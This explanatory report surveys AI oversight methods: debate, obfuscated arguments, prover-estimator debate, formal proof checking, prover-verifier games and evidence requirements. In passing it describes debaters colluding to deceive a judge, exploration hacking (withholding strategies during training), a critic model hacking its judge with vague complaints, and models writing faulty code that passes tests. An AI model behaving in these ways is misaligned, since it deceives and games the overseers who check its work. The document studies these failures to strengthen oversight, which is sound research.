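No people judged these debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in an article also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect this to become normal because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). In their plan, people write the debate's rules, audit the results and improve the design. This saves much human time, but the quality of oversight then depends on how well the audits detect errors that the AI judge misses.

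Even successful training would leave some errors. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute argues only that a system trained this way would be wrong in a small share of cases. It therefore limits the argument to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. For more important outputs, such as a finished research paper, it proposes holding several debates and using the output only if it passes all of them. Repeated debates would catch occasional slips, but not faults that both debaters always overlook.

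Debate also requires the debaters to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debaters that are already misaligned could instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and therefore propose starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to do this.

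## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Debate helps a judge only if the honest side can point to where its opponent's argument fails. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often prevent this with an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that such an argument is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the flaw with reasonable effort. Even the debater who made the argument doesn't know where the flaw is, unlike a programmer who has hidden a bug on purpose.

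Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people on physics questions. They chose judges who had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges were unlikely to work out the answers themselves. The debaters split each claim into smaller ones and argued about one of those, repeating this until they reached a claim the judge could assess. New rules, such as cross-examination, were meant to stop dishonest debaters from being vague or changing what they meant, but they didn't stop obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how often a better opponent would have succeeded.

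Building such an argument takes little knowledge. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. She claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it is the second, and otherwise it is the first. Alice can split each claim in two in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being that one.

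### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A computer can quickly show that a number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding any of them. For example, if 15 were prime, dividing 2^14 by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, and finding this out didn't require its factors, 3 and 5.

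Suppose Bob truthfully says that RSA-2048 is not prime. He reports the result of a primality test and proves that the test is reliable. Alice says the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and the number itself. She chooses X so that the two claims look equally likely to be false.

Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but he can't say which. If he could reliably answer questions like this, he could find a factor in about a thousand questions by repeatedly halving the range. Alice can copy his reply and say that his proof must contain a mistake, although she doesn't know where, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

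Barnes and Christiano call this a "simplistic illustration" and don't think it would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. Bob might persuade the judge that his proof is much easier to check than Alice's claims about factors. A failed search for mistakes would then be good evidence for his proof but poor evidence for her claims. The physics arguments are more worrying because honest arguments can look much like them.

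### Why checking a sample fails

If neither side can find the flaw, a judge could check some steps at random, but checking ten of 100 steps will find a single flaw only 10% of the time. Otherwise the judge will find nothing wrong, just as with a sound argument.

Finding no flaw in a sample of steps is therefore weak evidence that an argument is sound. If the judge at first thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one bad step, ten clean checks raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 53%, or 1/(1 + 0.9). Reaching 95% would take 95 clean checks. For an argument with a million steps and at most one flaw, it would take about 947,000, even if the judge never misjudged a step.

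Debate would then save hardly any work. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone able to run that many checks could have both debaters write out their whole arguments, then search them for flaws with a model trained to imitate a human checker.

Sampling works much better when a false conclusion requires many false steps, as with the earlier claim about what most papers support. Barnes and Christiano suggest that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make its conclusion false.

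### Why rejecting long arguments is no remedy

A judge could refuse every long argument that depends on all of its steps, but this would exclude many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano also wrote out parts of honest arguments for physics questions, and these had around 30 statements with less than half of the argument filled in. Where the debaters disagreed most about a final statement, one gave it a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is unreasonable to expect of somebody who doesn't know the subject.

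A judge can't reliably spot a dishonest argument by asking whether it reflects the debater's real reasons, because an expert who knows the answer from experience may have to construct a much longer argument for a layperson. A commenter on *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but the expert's suspicion may rest on a feeling, gained from many physics problems, that an approach will get messy, which is hard to justify to a judge.

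The opposite remedy, letting an opponent win by alleging a flaw without locating it, would invite empty objections. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model proposed solutions to mathematics problems and another always had to criticise them. The critic learned to call solutions incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones, although the solutions still became more accurate during training. The experiment shows how a critic can exploit a judge who gives too much weight to vague complaints, but the size of these effects is uncertain because the published comparison used only one random seed.

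Making debaters write out every step, as doubly-efficient debate does, avoids obfuscation but can take far too much work. If an AI system solves a problem in a million steps, and the version people can check needs the square of that number, the debaters would have to write out a trillion steps.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores another approach, in which the opponent tests whether the first debater can answer questions of the kind the argument relies on. In the RSA example, Bob could multiply two large primes of his own and ask Alice whether the product has a factor below some X. He would know the answer, and she probably wouldn't. The approach works only for some kinds of problem, partly because the opponent has to be able to make up a related question with a known answer.

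### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change who has to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover*, who argues for an answer. Bob is the *estimator*, who only has to say how likely her claims are to be true. The debate has four steps:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim.
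3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

a × (t − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, and t is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. The value of a is +1 if Alice said the probability was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, a similar reward depends on whether Bob's probabilities for the subclaims fit the probability he gave the claim they support, so he can't call the main claim unlikely and then accept everything that implies it.

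Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into four subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says just that, so he gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 75%. If Alice picks a subclaim and says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the fourth time. Her average reward is

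0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns Alice nothing on average unless she knows something about where the flaw is. She also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches Bob's estimate, so she would have earned more by telling the truth. If nobody can find the flaw, Alice does worse than an honest prover would, whereas in older versions of debate Bob would have lost. The protocol moves the work of searching from the side refuting a claim to the side making it.

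*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a proposed code change that puts all the logic into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. Bob, the estimator, can rate the code as unlikely to work without finding a single bug. To win honestly, Alice, the prover, would need to supply enough reliable tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob doubts any one of them.

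### What the proofs guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results:

- *Completeness*: an honest prover can guarantee a positive average reward, whatever the estimator does. She must know the answer to every subclaim, and her argument must not depend too heavily on small errors in them.
- *Soundness*: for every dishonest prover, there is an estimator that leaves her almost no average reward for lying, using a limited amount of extra computation. This holds even if her argument is obfuscated.

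If an honest prover can guarantee a reward of 1, a prover who answers 10% of questions wrongly can average at most about 0.9 against the right estimator. Training should therefore favour correct answers, although the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate.

The extra computation is limited only if Alice makes few subclaims at a time. In the proof, it grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, so adding one subclaim per round multiplies the estimator's work by about eight. The soundness proof also doesn't provide a practical way to build the estimator, because its method requires the true answers, which nobody can usually obtain in a reasonable time. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough estimator.

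### Why stability matters

Completeness requires *stability*, which limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Let ε be the highest chance that any single subclaim has the wrong answer. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, at every split and for every value of ε,

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

This must hold however the errors are related to one another. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

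Suppose 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies support it. The claim fails only if at least 20 of the 80 are wrong. If 20 of the 80, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 100% divided by 25%, or 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much less stable. If exactly one random step is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

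A dishonest estimator can easily lie about an unstable argument. Suppose Alice, the prover, has a correct 100-step proof, but Bob, the estimator, says that exactly one step is wrong and that he doesn't know which. He gives the conclusion a probability of zero, which is completely wrong, but gives each step 99%, which is off by only one percentage point. Alice can gain just 0.01 by challenging any one step. If the proof really did have one flaw that nobody could find, an honest Bob would give the same probabilities. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so the prover loses on average in both.

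With the drug studies, Bob would have to misjudge some studies by at least 25 percentage points to reject the conclusion completely, and Alice could earn much more by pointing this out. Stability also affects how many debates training requires. Up to constant factors, developers need about ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 100.

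The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the earlier definition of stability. That definition used the *conditional* probability that a subclaim is true given the answers to others, while the corrected one uses the *marginal* probability that it is true overall. The two can differ greatly. If exactly one of 100 steps, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 99% chance of being right overall, but once the first 99 turn out to be right, the last is certainly wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error.

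The correction leaves some doubt about how many arguments are stable. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support its basic claims. The 2026 paper doesn't repeat that proof. Even if it still holds, a judge would need to tell whether the evidence is independent. Ten studies that rely on the same faulty dataset, for example, could all be wrong.

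### Objections and replies

In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but said she didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. The stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She had always understood the problem as telling good arguments of this kind from bad ones. A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

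Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that honest provers will lose some debates, and argue that this errs on the side of safety. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for an answer, and training would reward it for finding one. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, but debaters could write those in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Barnes conceded that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

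This is a good answer for scientific questions that rest on many studies or experiments. It is less convincing for security, where one faulty path can make a whole program unsafe. Debaters may be unable to put the claim "no user can open another user's private files" in a stable form, and proving it formally could take a lot of work. Rejecting the claim is safe only if the overseer then keeps the program out of use.

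Some knowledge may have no suitable argument to support it, such as a diagnosis based on a pattern nobody can put into words. Barnes cites Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a system learns to translate without examples of translated text.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Geoffrey Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't answer. This rules out having a weaker, already trusted model act as the estimator for a more capable one.

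### The first test with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first full test of the protocol. They trained language models as both the estimator, to give accurate probabilities, and the prover, to find subclaims where the estimator was wrong. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and stronger AI models judged the final claims.

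Neither model clearly learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the quality of its probabilities fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it could read the passage.

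Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not produce it in training, and that scale wasn't the only reason for the failure. Their experiment is weak evidence that other causes contributed. Most of the work used a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model), which is tiny by current standards, though tests with three and eight billion also failed. Models that can't write relevant subclaims can't play the game properly under any reward. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the theory, and they list the small models among the likely causes of the failure.

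They also didn't test obfuscation. The debates were short, and no questions had deliberately hidden flaws. Other debate experiments have similar limits. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used mathematics problems, and a critic can probably find the error in most short solutions. According to Irving, experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wants experiments with well-trained human judges and a high standard of success, such as reaching the right answer nearly every time. A method can beat a poor baseline by a statistically significant margin and still be far too unreliable for oversight.

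### What a safety case would still need

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The 2025 sketch by UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows where a solution to obfuscated arguments would fit. It imagines an AI agent that does research inside an offline data centre for about 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and then sends back something like a research paper. Developers would have to establish that:

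- training has made the agent good at the debate game
- an agent that plays the game well is nearly always correct
- its error rate stays low after training
- the remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm

The link between playing the debate game well and giving correct answers depends on solving the obfuscation problem. UK AISI's sketch compares debate with an imaginary process in which human judges assess every possible argument and counterargument. This process would expose the flaw in an obfuscated argument, but would take far too long to run. Developers would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process. They would also need evidence that small errors don't change those answers, and the sketch leaves a blank where this evidence should go.

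Prover-estimator debate could fail here in another way, because it lacks cross-examination. Alice might use the word "safe" to mean "passes the tests" in one subclaim and "can't cause harm" in another. Each subclaim could be true while the conclusion was false, and a judge who saw only the last subclaim wouldn't notice that the meaning had changed.

Developers would also have to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might, for example, withhold a counterargument throughout training to keep people from learning about it. UK AISI suggests several ways to detect this, including training the estimator further while keeping the prover fixed. If the prover's reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that the estimator had already been playing as well as it could. None of these methods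 yet provides a reliable guarantee, and UK AISI says the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

Human judgment may be one of the hardest parts to get right, because training would reinforce any systematic errors in it. Irving is particularly concerned about this in automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

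## Requiring answers that are cheap to check

Even in a well-designed debate, somebody still has to judge an argument. An overseer can avoid much of this work by refusing any answer that doesn't come with an easy way to check it. The generator then has to make its work checkable, and the overseer doesn't have to refute unsupported answers. The support might be a formal proof, an explanation that a weaker checker can follow, or evidence such as quotations and tests.

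### How a computer checks a proof

A *formal proof* spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check. People write these proofs with programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq. Each has a small core, the *kernel*, which accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, rewrites 2a + 2b as 2(a + b), and applies the definition of "even". If the author skips the middle step because it seems obvious, the kernel rejects the proof unless the author names a rule that justifies the jump.

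Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. It doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People need to trust the kernel, but they don't need to trust the model or read its proof. They can also check a proof with several independently written kernels. Lean (2026) reports that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that no single kernel would catch.

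Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much reading this can save. The theorem is an "every" claim, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Reading those lines at one a minute would take more than 100 working years.

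### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal proofs about software used to take too much expert work for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude wrote the proofs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026), which total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, people would have needed 18,000 person-years to write them. This comparison overstates the new project's achievement,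 because AI-written proofs are probably wordier and the seL4 proof established much more. It showed that the system does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash.

The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run part of a library on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project automatically converted these tests into formal statements that no input causes a crash. While trying to prove the statements, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

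EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the guarantee. For every input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could establish this. But the guarantee has important limits:

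- It covers only the code that the 239 tests run, which may leave out other parts of a library.
- It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V chips, whereas most laptops and servers use other kinds.
- It relies on a mathematical model of the chip and of the Linux operating system, which could contain mistakes.
- It doesn't require the output to be right. A library that turned every photograph into a blank image would satisfy it.

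Other projects are already working on the second limit. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for x86, a much more widely used type of chip. Like the library proofs, it covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

The last limit is harder to remove. *Logic bugs* break the unwritten rules about how a program should behave, and Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A file-sharing program can show one user another's private files without crashing. To rule this out, someone has to write down which users may see which files. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its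 format. The proof was possible because that standard already existed.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they wanted. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files for OpenAI's mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. An overseer who relied on the checker alone would have wrongly accepted about 13% of the files.

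This check is easy when the statement is short and familiar. Anthropic reports that for Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because a proof could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has 17.4 million lines and passed six checkers. People can rely on the result without reading the proof, though they still can't explain why the hypothesis is true.

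Unfamiliar statements take much more work to check. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) obtained a proof of more than 100,000 lines in three weeks, in a branch of financial mathematics about which he calls himself "quite clueless". The main theorem is complex to state, and someone who knows the field would have to confirm that the formal version matches it. The cryptography company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that when it used Claude to verify some of its mathematics, writing the definitions that people had to trust was harder than writing the proofs. Putting the English and formal theorems side by side made the review significantly easier. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also say the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

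This still saves a lot of time. If the statement and its definitions take up 40 lines, and a reviewer needs five minutes per line, the review takes a little over three hours whether the proof has ten thousand lines or ten million.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified. One main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem on its own. Another AI agent attacked lean-zip with about 105 million fuzzing runs. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the part that opens archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file could crash it by listing an enormous size for its contents. The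 other was in code that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume is correct.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Most answers can't easily become formal proofs, but a model can learn to explain them in a way that a weaker checker can follow. One method is a *prover-verifier game*. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used it at OpenAI on school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored them. Each round had three steps:

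1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover received a random role for each problem. In the "helpful" role it had to write a correct solution that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role an incorrect one that did so.
3. The researchers added the new solutions to the examples for training the next verifier.

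The sneaky role makes the verifier harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that false ones can't easily imitate. In the most successful version, V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that problem, and the prover's reward is

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V′, if V′ is positive but the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

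A correct but unconvincing solution therefore loses a point even in the helpful role.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate. With the game, people's judgments of the helpful solutions improved from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and far more of them were correct.

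The game made the model's solutions clearer but less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. Because the clearer model gives twice as many wrong answers, it lets fewer errors through only if checkers miss them less than half as often. If checkers accept 50% of the more accurate model's wrong answers, for example, they must accept fewer than 25% of the clearer model's. The loss of accuracy is worth accepting mainly when an undetected error does much more harm than an unsolved problem.

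The game also worked only when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and the solutions were hard to read when it was as large as the prover. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people seemed to catch fewer of them, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A bigger obstacle is that the training needed correct answers, which developers don't have for the work they most need help checking.

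Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. Their system got 56.9% of problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their own version of the original game. The comparison with the original game may exaggerate the benefit, because the model in that game couldn't reason before writing its explanation. Kim and Lee also used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

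More capable models don't necessarily explain themselves better. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models parts of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12 ranked second to last at helping the weaker models. But the third most accurate ranked first, and the overall relationship between accuracy and helpfulness was weak, so high ability doesn't rule out clear reasoning.

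### Small checks with known odds

An overseer can also demand support after a model has answered. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a method in which a person asks for one detail at a time and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out, so the model cannot get it accepted by exhausting them.

For this to work, each check needs a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. That chance is sometimes very low. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, checking one requirement at random finds the problem only 1% of the time. A single flaw in a long argument is similarly hard to find by checking one step at random.

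Some tasks allow much stronger checks. Suppose an AI system multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the product C. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the overseer's computer can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

The test takes about three million multiplications. If even one of the million numbers in C is wrong, the test detects the error at least half of the time, because that number affects the result whenever r has a 1 in the matching position. Ten such tests would miss the error less than 0.1% of the time, whereas checking ten random numbers in C would miss a single wrong number 99.999% of the time.

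People make mistakes while checking, so every extra check adds a chance of rejecting a true claim. If someone carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes ten checks 82% of the time and 50 checks only 36% of the time. A few strong checks are therefore better than many weak ones. Splitting a hard check into small ones can still help, but only if each small check is much easier than the original.

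In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a second AI system asks the questions, which saves human time but loses the guarantee. The first model may defend a wrong answer persuasively, and the second may miss the flaw. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations in which the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

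### Evidence attached to claims

An overseer can require ordinary reports to include an exact quotation with its location, code that anyone can run, test results, or the recorded data. Suppose an AI system claims in a report that a safety audit found two failures of a backup pump, and the company has six audits of 40 pages each. All the times below are assumptions, including half a minute to skim a page.

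| Task | Bare claim | Claim with a quotation and page number |
|---|---|---|
| Find the passage | 60 minutes on average if it exists | 1 minute |
| Read the surrounding page | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Compare it with the claim | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total if the claim is true | 63 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total if no such passage exists | 120 minutes | 1 minute |

Requiring a quotation saves the checker the most work when the quoted passage doesn't exist. To refute the claim without a quotation, the checker has to go through all 240 pages, but they can see that a quotation is missing as soon as they open the cited page. This shows only that the generator failed to support its claim, not that no audit mentions the pump, but it is enough to send the report back. Software can also search for quotations, which would catch invented ones like those that AI critics produced in the debate training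 experiment.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. The next sentence might explain that engineers had switched the pump off on purpose, so the checker needs to read the surrounding page. A generator can also quote three studies that support its conclusion and omit ten that don't. A quotation from a single page also can't establish that none of the audits found a failure.

Recorded data lets a checker repeat a calculation, but it doesn't show that anyone took the measurements. If an AI agent reports that a change made a program 20% faster, the timings are better evidence when they come from a test server whose records the agent can't edit.

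Tests that run code are also harder to fool than a judge who only reads it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) generated up to 2,048 short programs for each task and selected one with either tests or a simple learned model that looked only at the code. With the tests, the selected program's average score rose from 0.08 to 0.83 as the number of candidates grew. With the learned model, the score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, because a larger pool contained more bad programs that the model rated highly. In a bigger version of the experiment, the score levelled off instead of falling, and stronger AI judges were harder to fool.

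The experiment couldn't measure the errors that tests miss, because it counted any program that passed the tests as correct. If a program passes n tests on randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below about 3/n, or 0.3% after 1,000 tests. But this bound does not rule out a backdoor triggered by one particular input, and it may not hold if the generator had access to the tests in advance. Wen and colleagues' models, for example, learned to write faulty programs that passed simple tests. Overseers should therefore keep some tests hidden from the generator.

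### Redesigning scientific papers

In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) proposes making scientific papers easier to check in a similar way. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and time, which discouraged some worthless submissions. AI has weakened that deterrent without making papers much easier to verify. Ma blames part of the difficulty on prose. Authors know which evidence and assumptions support each claim, but the paper often leaves these connections implicit, so every reviewer has to work them out again.

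Under the proposal, authors would publish a *blueprint* with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. A reviewer could inspect one claim and its support without reconstructing the whole argument, and attach an objection to the exact point in dispute. Software would flag obvious gaps, such as a claim marked as supported with no support attached.

The author does the extra work once, while every reader can benefit. Suppose a blueprint took 12 hours to write and saved each reader one hour. Four reviewers would save only four hours between them, but 100 careful readers would save 100, a net saving of 88 hours. Ma has built a prototype but describes the saving as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

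The proposal probably wouldn't restore the old filter. Ma expects AI to do much of the writing of blueprints, which would make them easier for honest authors to adopt but also easy to produce for people who mass-produce worthless papers. Ma accepts that such people could generate plausible blueprints and argues only that some inconsistencies would be easier to find. An author can also hide the hardest part of an argument in one vague box, and a neat diagram can link a claim to an experiment that never took place.

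Another option is to accept papers only with proof that they have been checked. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before publication, began requiring survey articles to have passed peer review. This spares the website's moderators the checking, but shifts it to journal and conference reviewers rather than to the people who submit the surveys.

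### Which work suits each design

| Design | Well suited to | Poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | mathematics, cryptography, and software with a precise specification | claims about the physical world, or software whose users can't say exactly what they want |
| Training for legibility | calculations and derivations, if developers have correct answers to train on | judgments based on patterns that nobody can put into words |
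| Random checks with known odds | large computations with a suitable test | long arguments with a single flaw |
| Quotations with locations | summaries, and legal or historical research | claims that no evidence exists |
| Runnable code, tests and data | data analysis and routine software | rare failures, deliberate backdoors and invented data |
| Blueprints | research built on explicit claims and evidence | interpretive research, such as ethnography |

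Some valuable work doesn't fit any of these designs, including long-term forecasts, company strategy and much conceptual research on AI safety. Requiring certificates would exclude this work. It would also encourage generators to replace a useful claim, such as "this program is safe to use", with a weaker one that is easier to certify, such as "this program won't crash".

For forecasts, Reddy M and Karmakar suggest having AI systems state claims as probabilities and scoring them once the outcome is known. Under a suitable scoring rule, a system does best by stating the probability it believes. For example, the penalty could be the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A system that believes an event has a 70% chance then has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%. This works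 for a forecast of next month's sales but is much less useful for a claim that an AI system will remain safe for ten years, because people have to decide whether to use the system long before they know the outcome.

An overseer can still require certificates for the parts of such work that allow them, such as calculations and sources, and save human attention for the rest. But people may then trust an unchecked conclusion too much because other parts of the work were checked. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment became more confident in an AI system's wrong answers while researching them, and a reviewer who has just confirmed 40 accurate quotations could easily become more confident in a wrong conclusion too.

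## Using AI assistance and choosing what people check

Some work can't come with a certificate, so people have to check it themselves, which can use up much of the time AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. An overseer can make each hour of checking more useful by giving people AI help to find faults, or by sending them only the cases where their judgment adds most.

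### Sending people the uncertain cases

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas on fact-checking. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, writes an explanation for each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format and used the most common verdict. The AI's *confidence* is the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs give the verdict "accurate", the confidence is 0.61.

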